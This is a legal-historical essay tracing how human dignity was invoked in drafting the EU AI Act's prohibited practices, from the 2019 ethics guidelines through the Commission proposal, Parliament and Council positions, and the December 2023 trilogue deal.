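# How human dignity entered the drafting of the EU AI Act's prohibited practices

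## What does the AI Act ban, and what does human dignity mean in EU law?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of AI practices outright. Its legislators gave their reason in one sentence of the preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 28* page. They wrote that manipulation, exploitation and social control by means of AI are "particularly harmful and abusive" and should be prohibited because they conflict with the Union's values. Respect for human dignity comes first among those values, followed by freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. They also cited fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child. Some legal background is needed before turning to the drafts to see how dignity came to be listed first and whether it settled anything about what the Act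 bans.

Most of the Act, which dates from 2024, sets conditions. A firm that sells a "high-risk" system, for instance one that sorts job applications, must document it, test it and arrange for human oversight. Article 5 instead forbids companies and public authorities to sell or use AI for certain purposes, on pain of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, well before most other parts of the Act. In plain words, the 2024 text bans:

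- (a) manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, where significant harm is likely;
- (b) exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely;
- (c) social scoring, meaning the rating of people on behaviour or personal traits so that the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
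- (e) building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
- (f) inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) sorting people by bodily features to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- (h) live remote biometric identification by police in public spaces (identifying people at a distance from features such as the face, by comparison with a database), except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack.

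An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added further prohibitions in 2026.

The word "dignity" appears in the Act's recitals but in none of these eight provisions. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the first article of an EU law, and their legal weight is limited. Under the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, the institutions' manual for people who draft legislation, recitals should state concise reasons for the main provisions and must not contain rules or "political exhortations". These reasons allow the people affected by a law to learn why the institutions used their powers, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to review that use.

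The Court of Justice of the European Communities applied the limits in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005). A German company had collected an export refund on cheese sent to Yugoslavia for processing, and the customs office later wanted the money back. One recital in the relevant regulation described the refund rates as meant for cheese that people would eat directly, and the German judges asked whether this ruled out the refund. The Court held that it did not, because a preamble "has no binding legal force" and nobody can rely on it to depart from the articles or to read them in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

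The same holds for recital 28. A regulator cannot use it to ban a practice that Article 5 does not list, even if the practice degrades people. A company whose system fits one of the article's descriptions cannot avoid the ban by showing that nobody's dignity suffered. The recital can still matter when a term such as "significant harm" is open to interpretation and a judge has to consider the rule's purpose.

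### Dignity as a value and as a right

Human dignity appears in two EU texts of the highest rank. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the Union's founding values, starting with respect for human dignity, followed by freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. Recital 28 of the AI Act repeats the first five. The other text is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has been legally binding since 2009. Its Article 1 reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected."

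*Exploring the limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* examines Article 51(1) of the Charter, which addresses the Charter to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. The Charter therefore bound the institutions that wrote the AI Act. Article 51(1) does not name private companies, whereas a prohibition in an EU regulation applies to them directly.

The Charter's official Explanations, as published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights under *Article 1*, describe dignity as "not only a fundamental right in itself" but also "the real basis of fundamental rights". According to the Explanations, this means that nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity. Dignity is also part of the substance of every other Charter right, so the state must respect it even when it lawfully restricts one of those rights. The Explanations are not law, but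 the treaties require courts to give them due regard.

Recital 28 mentions dignity as a value. It names the rights to non-discrimination, data protection and privacy and the rights of the child, but not the right to dignity in Article 1 of the Charter. The difference between a value and a right had some practical importance while legislators were working on the Act, because the right to dignity had hardly any case law of its own. *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice first found a breach of Article 1 on 21 April 2026, almost two years after the legislators had finished the AI Act.

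That case concerned a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted minors' access to content about homosexuality and gender reassignment, and whose title linked these topics to paedophilia. In its press release *Values of the European Union* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union attributed the violation to the law's treatment of a group of people as a threat to society because of their identity, which established or reinforced their social "invisibility". This reasoning about stigma is of some help in assessing a system that sorts people by inferred sexual orientation, but much less in assessing one that manipulates shoppers.

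### Why dignity is held to admit no balancing

Most Charter rights can be limited. Article 52(1) allows a limitation if the law provides for it, it leaves the essence of the right intact, and it is proportionate, meaning that it is necessary and genuinely serves a public interest or the rights of others. For example, police limit the right to data protection when they store fingerprints, and a court will ask whether their aim is important enough and whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved it.

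Lawyers commonly hold that dignity is exempt from this exercise. One reason is the word "inviolable" in Article 1. Another comes from the Explanations: if dignity must be respected even where a right is restricted, then it sets a limit on every restriction, and it would make little sense to weigh that limit against the restriction's aims. However, Article 52(1) refers to the Charter's rights and freedoms in general and makes no express exception for Article 1.

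The Hungarian judgment is consistent with the strict view but does not quite prove it. Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, observes in SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* that the proportionality test in the judgment is often cursory or missing. She attributes this mainly to the ban on direct discrimination, whose essence the Hungarian law had violated, but wishes the Court had explained its reasoning more fully.

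If dignity cannot be balanced against other interests, the whole argument is about whether a given treatment violates it. A court that finds a violation has decided the case, so much depends on the test it uses to find one.

### The object formula

The best-known test for a violation of dignity comes from Germany, where Article 1 of the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, also declares dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed the object formula, which holds that someone violates dignity by degrading a particular person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The formula derives from Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and never simply means, although McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, warns that it is far from clear what Kant meant in the passage lawyers usually have in mind.

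Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula, with varying results. In 1969 it held that the state may not register and catalogue a person's whole personality like a thing, even for anonymous statistics, a concern similar to later worries about social scoring. It nevertheless upheld the household survey at issue. A year later, in a case on secret wiretapping, it conceded that the formula can only indicate a direction, since people are often mere objects of circumstances, and of the law, without any loss of dignity. The court gave the formula full effect in 2006, when it struck down a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft because the state would have been using the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others, however many lives on the ground were at stake.

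The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe and not to the EU, applies the same idea to the death penalty. It regards the penalty as incompatible with dignity partly because it makes the individual "a mere object of State punishment", according to the summary of its case law in the University of Exeter's *Dignity & Democracy*. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) applies the idea to software. It borrows a list of three ways to violate dignity: humiliating people, using them as exchangeable means, and treating their contribution as superfluous. It counts large-scale data collection for online advertising as an example of the second, because the practice turns individuals into data points that serve profit.

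Article 5 does not ban that kind of advertising. If the drafters had used only the object formula to decide what to ban, the list of bans would probably be longer, or at least different.

### Omega: dignity as a reason to ban a business

Dignity had supported a ban on a commercial activity in EU law before the Charter became binding. Omega, a German company, ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn where players fired laser guns resembling sub-machine guns at sensors, some of them on other players' jackets. In September 1994 the city's police authority forbade games of "playing at killing" people and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for each game played. Omega argued that the order infringed the freedom to provide services across borders, because it bought its equipment from a British firm and the game was lawful in Britain.

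The German Federal Administrative Court considered the game an affront to human dignity. Its reasons, set out in the judgment of 14 October 2004 that Trüe reprints in *Introduction to EU Law*, differ somewhat from those behind the object formula. The court accepted that nobody had degraded an opponent. It saw the harm in the attitude the game could awaken in players, which denies each person's claim to respect, and it held that players could not waive dignity for the sake of entertainment. It also thought that a principle of this importance might make any inquiry into proportionality unnecessary.

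The Court of Justice upheld the ban with different reasoning. It accepted respect for dignity as a general principle of EU law and its protection as a legitimate reason to restrict trade. It also held that member states need not all share Germany's conception of dignity. But it still examined whether the ban was necessary, and found that it was, because the police had prohibited only the variant of the laser game with human targets.

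This is consistent with the view that dignity cannot be balanced against other interests, because dignity was the aim of the order and the Court tested only the burden on a business. Article 5 of the AI Act has the same structure. It restricts the freedom of AI companies, and dignity is one of its stated aims. A legislator who invokes dignity for such a ban must still limit the ban to what that aim requires.

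### A common core and many conceptions

McCrudden compared human rights texts and judgments from many jurisdictions and found that they agree on a minimum core of human dignity with three elements. The first is that every human being has intrinsic worth. The second is that others must respect that worth, and that some forms of treatment are incompatible with it. The third is that the state exists for the individual, not the other way round.

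Beyond the core, courts disagree about what the worth consists in, which treatment violates it and what the state must therefore do. Judges have cited dignity to lift restrictions on abortion in the United States and to impose restrictions on dwarf-throwing in France. McCrudden concludes that the concept gives judges more discretion. Critics reply that the shared core is more solid and useful than this suggests, and that the disagreements are more marginal.

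McCrudden's account of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the part most relevant to legislative drafting. The philosopher Jacques Maritain advised the negotiators to agree on which practices to prohibit, such as torture, and to leave aside why they were wrong. The negotiators then used dignity in the text where the lack of a common theory would have been embarrassing. "Everyone could agree that human dignity was central, but not why or how," McCrudden writes. The word was meaningful to all of them, but it meant different things to different people. The same thing could easily happen in the preamble to an EU law, which needs a majority among several hundred members of parliament and another among 27 governments.

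### How an EU law is made, and on what powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each work out a position on the proposal, usually as amendments. Negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Researchers can compare the successive versions of the text, but there is no full public record of the negotiations.

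Every EU law also needs a legal basis, a treaty article that gives the institutions the power to adopt it. The AI Act has two, both in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 16 allows rules to protect personal data, and the Act relies on it for its limits on three police uses of AI: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and risk assessments of individuals. The other prohibitions rest on Article 114.

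Neither article mentions dignity, and the Charter gives the EU no new powers. Dignity could give legislators a reason for a ban, but their authority to pass it had to come from the EU's powers over the market or data protection. Omega helps to explain how a ban can count as a market measure. Since each state may protect dignity in its own way, one could outlaw a scoring system that its neighbour allows. A single EU-wide ban removes that obstacle to trade.

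## How did dignity travel from the 2019 ethics guidelines to the April 2021 proposal?

Dignity came into the EU's work on AI as an ethical principle, before the Commission had committed to a law. In June 2018 the Commission set up an expert group and asked its 52 members for two non-binding documents, one setting out ethics guidelines and the other making recommendations on policy and investment. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) was published for consultation on 18 December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments. The group's final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) followed on 8 April 2019. In revising the draft, the members strengthened the text on dignity but weakened the passages about scoring.

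### Dignity and scoring in the two versions

Respect for human dignity comes first in the list of fundamental rights in both versions. In the draft, the members defined it as an "intrinsic worth" that neither other people nor new technologies can diminish, and they cited McCrudden's article in a footnote. They wrote that, in the context of AI, dignity means people deserve respect as individuals, "rather than merely as data subjects". The contrast is rather weak, because "data subject" is the ordinary term in EU data protection law for the person a piece of data is about, and the law gives data subjects rights.

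The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, contrasted moral subjects with "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". The wording is close to the German object formula, but that does not prove the expert group took it from there. Two of the verbs, "scored" and "manipulated", match practices that the Commission proposed to ban two years later, although the guidelines attached no prohibition to the sentence.

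The draft did contain something close to a prohibition elsewhere, under citizens' rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The members dropped this sentence, which held the only outright "never", from the final text. They kept a longer passage on "normative citizen scoring", by which they meant a general rating of someone's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity". In the draft, they were concerned about large-scale scoring of this kind by public authorities. In the final version, they added private actors and wrote that scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair.

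In the draft, the members objected to scoring on grounds of citizens' freedom and autonomy. They added non-discrimination in the final text, but did not base their objection on dignity in either version.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI linked dignity to autonomy in its draft guidelines, where it used dignity to show how a right leads to practical guidance. It reasoned that human beings have inherent value, so the principle of autonomy requires that they be free to make choices about their own lives. To make those choices, they need enough information to agree or refuse, which the group called the value of informed consent. On this reasoning, scoring people without their consent indirectly offends their dignity.

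An argument that rests on consent supports requiring consent as the remedy, so for scoring in a limited field, such as schools or driving licences, the members recommended a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out. The German court in the Omega case had used dignity differently. It held that willing players could not waive their dignity, and this reasoning can support a ban even where everyone has agreed to take part.

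### The dispute over red lines

Some members had wanted outright bans. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, interviewed several of them shortly after the guidelines came out, including Thomas Metzinger, an ethics researcher at the University of Mainz. He said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

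According to Metzinger, the industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment, so the only sources for this account are two members who were unhappy with the outcome.

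The group's make-up lends it some support. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 with the lobby associations, which was half the group. By comparison, they counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

All four subjects on Metzinger's list appear in the December 2018 draft, in a section already titled "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members stated there that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. So the milder heading was in place before the public consultation began, and any dispute over it took place earlier, in private.

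Metzinger also complained, with slight exaggeration, that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. In the April 2019 text, the members wrote that some rights are absolute and allow no balancing, and they gave human dignity as the example. But they named no use of AI that would violate it, so a company reading the guidelines would not have learned of anything it had to stop doing. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise "of which I am not proud", but still the best in the world on its subject.

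The call for a ban returned within three months, in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of 26 June. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting them. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders belonged to the group, listed the most striking points in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The list begins with a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals. It later includes a call to define red lines with stakeholders and a milder request to refrain from "unjustified" identification and profiling through biometric recognition. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that also had a seat in the group, welcomed the call for a scoring ban but thought the document as a whole focused far too much on increasing the use of AI.

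It is unclear why the members could agree on a ban in June but not in April. The guidelines were voluntary advice for anyone who builds or uses AI, whereas the recommendations were addressed to governments, and the members may have found it easier to agree on a ban that someone else would have to write.

### A White Paper without bans

The European Commission did not take up the ban at first. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, asked for comments on a future law that would impose requirements on "high-risk" uses. It proposed no prohibitions, though it mentioned that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended a complete ban for the most dangerous systems.

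The Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence mentions dignity several times, nearly always in a list. Near the beginning, the Commission wrote that European AI should rest on "values and fundamental rights such as human dignity and privacy protection". It later listed harm to dignity among the kinds of immaterial harm that AI can cause, and dignity among the rights that AI can breach. None of these passages explains how the use of AI might violate dignity.

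The exception is a footnote in the section on remote biometric identification, which the European Commission said carries specific risks for fundamental rights. The footnote lists "people's dignity" as its first example, followed by private life, data protection, non-discrimination and freedom of assembly. It cites a 2019 paper on facial recognition by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in which the agency argued that people who feel watched may change their behaviour, avoid places such as railway stations and withdraw from social life. The footnote is a documented link between dignity and a practice that the Commission later proposed to ban.

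For the time being, the Commission classed remote biometric identification as always high-risk and announced a broad debate on "the specific circumstances, if any," that might justify its use in public places. A draft of the White Paper leaked in January 2020 had gone further by considering a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces, perhaps for three to five years, while the authorities worked out how to assess and manage the risks. Even in that draft, the Commission leaned against a ban because it feared hindering the technology's development and preferred to enforce existing data protection law. A moratorium of this kind is a precaution, and it fits badly with an argument from dignity because, if the practice treats people as objects, five years of study will not change that.

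More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper. Of these, 28% wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, and another 29% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it there. Another 15% would have allowed it in certain cases and under conditions, while 6% saw no need for more rules. Among private citizens, 55% supported a ban. The figures don't show whether supporters of a ban were thinking of dignity, privacy or something else.

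Parliament gave dignity a larger role than the Commission had. In its resolution of 20 October 2020 on ethical aspects of AI, it asked the Commission for a law and attached a draft. One article would have required AI to be developed, deployed and used "in full respect of human dignity, autonomy and safety". This would have made dignity a binding standard for AI systems in general, not just a reason in a preamble. Yet the draft had no list of banned practices. It reserved remote biometric identification in public areas for public authorities acting in a substantial public interest, which amounts to a ban for companies only. Parliament called for a ban on intrusive social scoring by public authorities in a separate resolution, on AI and international law, in January 2021.

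### The four bans of April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. Article 5 contained four prohibitions, all narrower than those in force today. Recital 15 introduced them with a sentence that became recital 28 of the Act almost word for word. Human dignity already came first in that sentence's list of values. Recitals 16 to 18 gave more specific reasons.

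| Proposed ban | Recital | Specific reasons | Dignity named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause physical or psychological harm | 16 | People cannot perceive the influence and may come to harm | No |
| Exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, with the same likely harm | 16 | Children and other vulnerable people may come to harm | No |
| Social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf | 17 | Discrimination, exclusion of groups, dignity, equality and justice | Yes |
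| Live remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions | 18 | Intrusion into private life, a feeling of constant surveillance, deterrence from assembly, little chance to correct errors | No |

Social scoring is therefore the only one of the four prohibited practices for which the Commission gave dignity as a specific reason. It also used stronger wording there, writing in recital 17 that scoring may violate "the right to dignity" (Article 1 of the Charter), whereas recital 15 refers to dignity as a value.

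This is hard to reconcile with limiting the ban to public authorities. A private company that rates people's trustworthiness and shuts them out of unrelated services treats them much as a government would, and the expert group had worried about both in 2019. The Charter's focus on public bodies might explain the limit but did not require it, and Parliament and the Council later extended the ban to companies.

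In recital 18, the Commission left out the dignity argument it had made in its White Paper. It still warned that people who feel constantly watched may stay away from gatherings, much as the Agency for Fundamental Rights had, but it now described this as a matter of private life and freedom of assembly.

Leaving out the word "dignity" made the exceptions easier to defend. The proposal allowed police to use the technology to search for victims such as missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects of serious crimes. A legislator can weigh privacy against these aims but, on the strict view, cannot weigh dignity against anything. Whether the drafters omitted the word for this reason is guesswork.

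### Why these four?

The list of prohibitions was still unsettled late in the process. A draft of the law that leaked a week before publication also had four, but they were different. It would have banned manipulation through the design of user interfaces wherever it led people to act to their own detriment, a far broader ban than one on subliminal techniques. It would also have banned targeting people's vulnerabilities, indiscriminate surveillance of the whole population, and general-purpose social scoring, whether or not a public authority did it. Live biometric identification would have needed prior authorisation but would not have been banned.

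The recital above this earlier list already cited human dignity and other Union values. The drafters removed one ban, added another and narrowed the remaining three, but they barely changed the stated justification, which was evidently general enough to fit either list.

The Commission's preparatory analysis of the policy options gave more specific reasons for the bans. It justified the ban on manipulation by citing the growing power of algorithms to influence people's choices without their awareness, which interferes with personal autonomy, and noted that the Council of Europe and UNICEF had made similar recommendations. It justified the ban on social scoring by citing democracy, freedom and the principle that all people should be treated with dignity and as equals before the law. Its examples were China's social credit system and two European systems, Gladsaxe in Denmark and SyRI in the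 Netherlands.

The Commission chose a position on biometric identification between a complete ban and ordinary high-risk rules. It reasoned that a complete ban would prevent police from using the technology even against an imminent terrorist threat, while ordinary high-risk rules would not prevent arbitrary use.

The same analysis covers practices the Commission decided not to ban. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had asked it to prohibit, among other things, predictive policing, individual risk assessments in criminal law, and AI in border control and the allocation of social benefits. The Commission replied that these uses could be beneficial if transparent, accurate, non-discriminatory and subject to human oversight. It left the exploitative profiling of voters and consumers to data protection law, consumer law and its recently proposed Digital Services Act.

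When the Commission described the problems that the law should solve, it used the object formula outright, saying that the right to dignity requires treating every individual as a human being and not as a mere object. It gave two main examples of possible violations, neither of which the proposal banned. One was deceiving people into believing that they are dealing with a person rather than a machine. The other was judging someone's likelihood of reoffending, or of becoming a victim of domestic violence, from data about other people, because such an assessment no longer rests on the individual's own situation and merits.

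The Commission did not propose banning the deception or the risk assessments. To address the deception, it proposed a duty to inform people, and it proposed subjecting the risk assessments to the safeguards for high-risk systems.

The practices the Commission did propose to ban do not match its concern with dignity much better. It discussed manipulation under the heading of dignity and autonomy, but recital 16 does not mention dignity. It discussed scoring mainly as a threat to privacy, yet recital 17 mentions the right to dignity. For remote biometric identification, it listed dignity among the interests at stake and then left it out of recital 18. If the Commission had used the object formula to choose which practices to ban, crime prediction would have belonged in Article 5 at least as much as live face recognition.

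The Commission demonstrably took the ban on scoring from the expert group, since it credited the group's June 2019 recommendations by name, along with the demands of non-governmental organisations and Parliament. It did not adopt the ethics guidelines' reasons for objecting to scoring, which were autonomy and non-discrimination. Nor did it cite the guidelines' sentence about people as objects to be "scored" and "manipulated" when it justified the bans on those two practices. That sentence may well have influenced officials who had worked with the group for two years, but their wording is also what one would expect from any European lawyer who knew the object formula.

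## What did Parliament, Council and the trilogue change?

The Commission had used the object formula to explain what is wrong with predicting a person's crimes, but left that practice off its list of bans. Two data protection bodies objected within two months, in a joint opinion published on 18 June 2021. They were the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. They wanted Article 5 to ban crime prediction and several other practices, and based part of their argument on dignity.

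### The data protection authorities' case for more bans

The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) treats intrusive uses of AI, "especially those who may affect human dignity", as candidates for prohibition rather than for the high-risk category. The two bodies thought Article 5 risked "paying lip service" to the Union's values, because its conditions were so narrow that the bans might have no practical effect. For instance, the ban on manipulation required physical or psychological harm, and the ban on social scoring covered only public authorities.

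Crime prediction was the only specific practice for which the authorities relied on dignity. They wrote that having a computer classify people's future behaviour "independent of one's own free will" affects human dignity. They expected police and judges to defer to the result, "thereby objectifying the human being affected", and concluded that such systems touch "the essence of the right to human dignity". Since the Charter does not allow limits on a right to touch its essence, they were in effect arguing that no public benefit could justify the practice. The Commission had considered safeguards sufficient.

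The authorities objected to remote biometric identification on grounds of privacy and proportionality. They pointed out that to find a few people in an airport, a system must process the data of everyone who passes through. They also feared that people would lose any expectation of anonymity in public, and with it some of their freedom to speak, assemble and move about. They called for a general ban, covering all users and purposes, on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including gait, voice and keystrokes.

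They also attacked the exceptions the Commission had proposed for the police, arguing that there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the cameras continuously. The Commission's focus on live identification made little sense to them, because identifying protesters from recordings a week later also deters people from protesting.

In their joint opinion, the EU's privacy regulators wanted to ban biometric categorisation because of discrimination, and called the inference of emotions "highly undesirable" without explaining why. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, had been campaigning for such limits for over a year. Its *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* described the joint opinion as the strongest stance yet and quoted its sentence on dignity.

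### The Council extends one ban and loosens another

The member states' governments were less ambitious. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the negotiating position that ministers adopted unanimously on 6 December, keeps the four prohibitions in the Commission's proposal but changes their scope and, in one case, the reason for the prohibition.

Parliament and the Council extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, as the data protection authorities had asked. In recital 17 they kept the Commission's sentence that scoring "may violate the right to dignity and non-discrimination" and applied it to companies as well. They also added that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose, presumably meaning evaluations such as a bank's check on a borrower.

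The Commission had objected to hidden influence because it could harm people. In recital 16, the ministers added the reason that manipulative techniques can undermine people's autonomy and freedom to choose. The expert group had derived autonomy from dignity in its 2018 draft, but the recital does not mention dignity. The ministers also extended the protection of vulnerable groups to people in a difficult social or economic situation.

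On live remote biometric identification, they gave the police more room:

- The Commission would have allowed it against a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety. The ministers deleted "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure.
- The Commission would have allowed the search for suspects of 32 types of serious crime, where the maximum sentence is at least three years. The ministers added other offences with a maximum of at least five years.
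- They stated that prisons and border control areas do not count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban would not apply there.

They left the Commission's reasons for this ban in recital 18 as they were.

### Parliament's longer list

Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the procedure file for the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Official Journal printed the amendments next to the Commission's wording as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

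In two of the new recitals, members stated outright that certain AI systems violate human dignity. Recital 16a covers biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics, such as gender identity, ethnic origin, migration status, religion or disability. Members wrote that such systems "are particularly intrusive, violate human dignity and hold great risk of discrimination". Recital 26a covers systems that predict crimes, administrative offences or fraud from profiling, personality traits, location or past offences. Members wrote that these systems "violate human dignity" as well as the presumption of innocence.

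The data protection authorities are a likely source for recital 26a, since they had made the same argument and Parliament added a reference to their opinion at the start of the law. Parliament seems to have added dignity to recital 16a on its own initiative, because the authorities had objected to categorisation on grounds of discrimination.

Parliament also strengthened the language on social scoring. The Commission and the Council had written that scoring "may violate" the right to dignity, and Parliament deleted "may". Like the Council, it extended the ban to companies.

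For the remaining bans, members did not mention dignity:

- They banned live remote biometric identification in public spaces for everyone, companies included, and deleted every exception. To the Commission's reasons they added that the technology gives its users "a position of uncontrollable power" and that its errors can discriminate.
- They banned later identification from recorded footage, unless a judge had authorised it in advance and it was strictly necessary to investigate a specific serious crime that had already taken place. They treated this as an extension of the case against live identification.
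- They banned the untargeted scraping of facial images because it can "add to the feeling of mass surveillance" and lead to gross violations of rights such as privacy.
- They banned emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education, citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same expression does not reliably indicate the same emotion.

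The objection to emotion recognition is mainly about accuracy rather than dignity, so it loses force if the systems get better. Someone who believes that an employer degrades workers by reading their feelings from their faces would object even more to an accurate system.

Parliament also wanted dignity in the binding part of the law outside Article 5. Its proposed Article 4a would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles. One was that AI should serve people and respect "human dignity and personal autonomy". This duty was limited, because members specified that the principles could be applied "without creating new obligations".

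Parliament would also have forbidden EU companies to export the prohibited systems. Members reasoned that a practice that is unacceptable in the Union because of its effect on fundamental rights is equally unacceptable elsewhere. This comes close to basing the bans on the worth of every person, wherever they live. The final Act contains no export ban.

### The agreement of December 2023

Negotiators from the three institutions met in five trilogues between June and December 2023. The most detailed official account of the result is the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note dated 26 January in which its presidency explained the deal to the member states' ambassadors. The presidency wrote that the early meetings had left open, among other things, "the prohibitions and law enforcement package". This wording suggests that the negotiators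 bargained over the new bans and police powers together.

The ambassadors revised the Council's mandate on 29 November and 1 December, and the last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. By then the governments had accepted several of Parliament's bans in reduced form. The presidency described the result as "a very limited prohibition of biometric categorization" and "a limited and targeted ban on individual predictive policing".

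The ban on scraping facial images survived almost intact. The others lost a good deal:

- **Biometric categorisation.** The final ban covers the inference of only a few traits, such as race, political opinions and sexual orientation. Gender identity, migration status and disability, all on Parliament's list, are missing.
- **Crime prediction.** The ban applies only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime. Parliament's references to administrative offences and past criminal behaviour disappeared.
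- **Emotion recognition.** Of Parliament's four settings, only workplaces and education remained, and the negotiators added the medical and safety exceptions. Police and border guards may use the technology under the rules for high-risk systems.
- **Later identification.** Parliament's near-ban became a set of high-risk rules. Police need an authorisation, but they can obtain it up to 48 hours afterwards, and an administrative authority can grant it if a court can review the decision.
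- **Live identification.** Parliament's ban for all users shrank back to a ban for the police, and the exceptions returned. For shops, stadiums and other private users, the legislators relied on existing data protection law, under which national authorities had already prohibited some uses.

The bans on police uses do not apply throughout the Union. They rest on the treaty article on data protection, and Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on police and criminal justice, while Ireland has a partial one. Denmark is therefore not bound by the ban on live identification by police, or by the bans on categorisation and crime prediction as far as they concern police work. The treaties determine where these bans apply, regardless of how gravely a practice offends dignity.

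### Who wanted the police exceptions?

The exceptions for live identification came from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Council widened them and Parliament removed them, so their return in December 2023 was a success for the governments. According to the Council presidency's note, the list of prohibitions matched the changes that the ambassadors had accepted in advance, and the deal preserved "all the exceptions for law enforcement authorities" that the governments had added elsewhere in the Act. These included a fast-track procedure that lets police use a high-risk system in urgent cases before it has passed the usual checks.

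The presidency had a motive to present the deal as a victory, because it was asking the ambassadors to endorse it. But Parliament did get narrower exceptions in the final Act, as published by the Council of the EU, than the ministers had wanted in 2022. The search for suspects now requires an offence listed in an annex, with a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. The additional category of other offences is gone. A threat to infrastructure counts only if it would put people's lives or physical safety in imminent danger.

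The Act also has more safeguards. Police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and, as a rule, register the system. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone. In return for its exceptions elsewhere in the Act, the Council had to accept that data protection authorities, or bodies with comparable independence, would supervise high-risk AI in policing.

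The note does not name the governments that pressed hardest for the exceptions or give their arguments. It is also unclear why Parliament's negotiators gave up a complete ban that their colleagues had backed by a large majority. They may have traded it for the other prohibitions, which would fit the talk of a "package", or they may have concluded that the governments would never agree to it.

### What happened to the reasons

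The recitals changed along with the bans. The table compares the reasons the institutions gave for banning each practice and omits the general sentence that introduces them all.

| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation | Hidden influence, likely harm | Significant harm, including harm that builds up over time | Autonomy, free choice, significant harm |
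| Social scoring | May violate **dignity**; discrimination | Violates **dignity**; discrimination | May violate **dignity**; discrimination |
| Live biometric identification | Private life, surveillance, assembly | The same, plus uncontrollable power and biased errors | As in 2021, plus biased errors |
| Later biometric identification | No ban | As for live identification | No ban |
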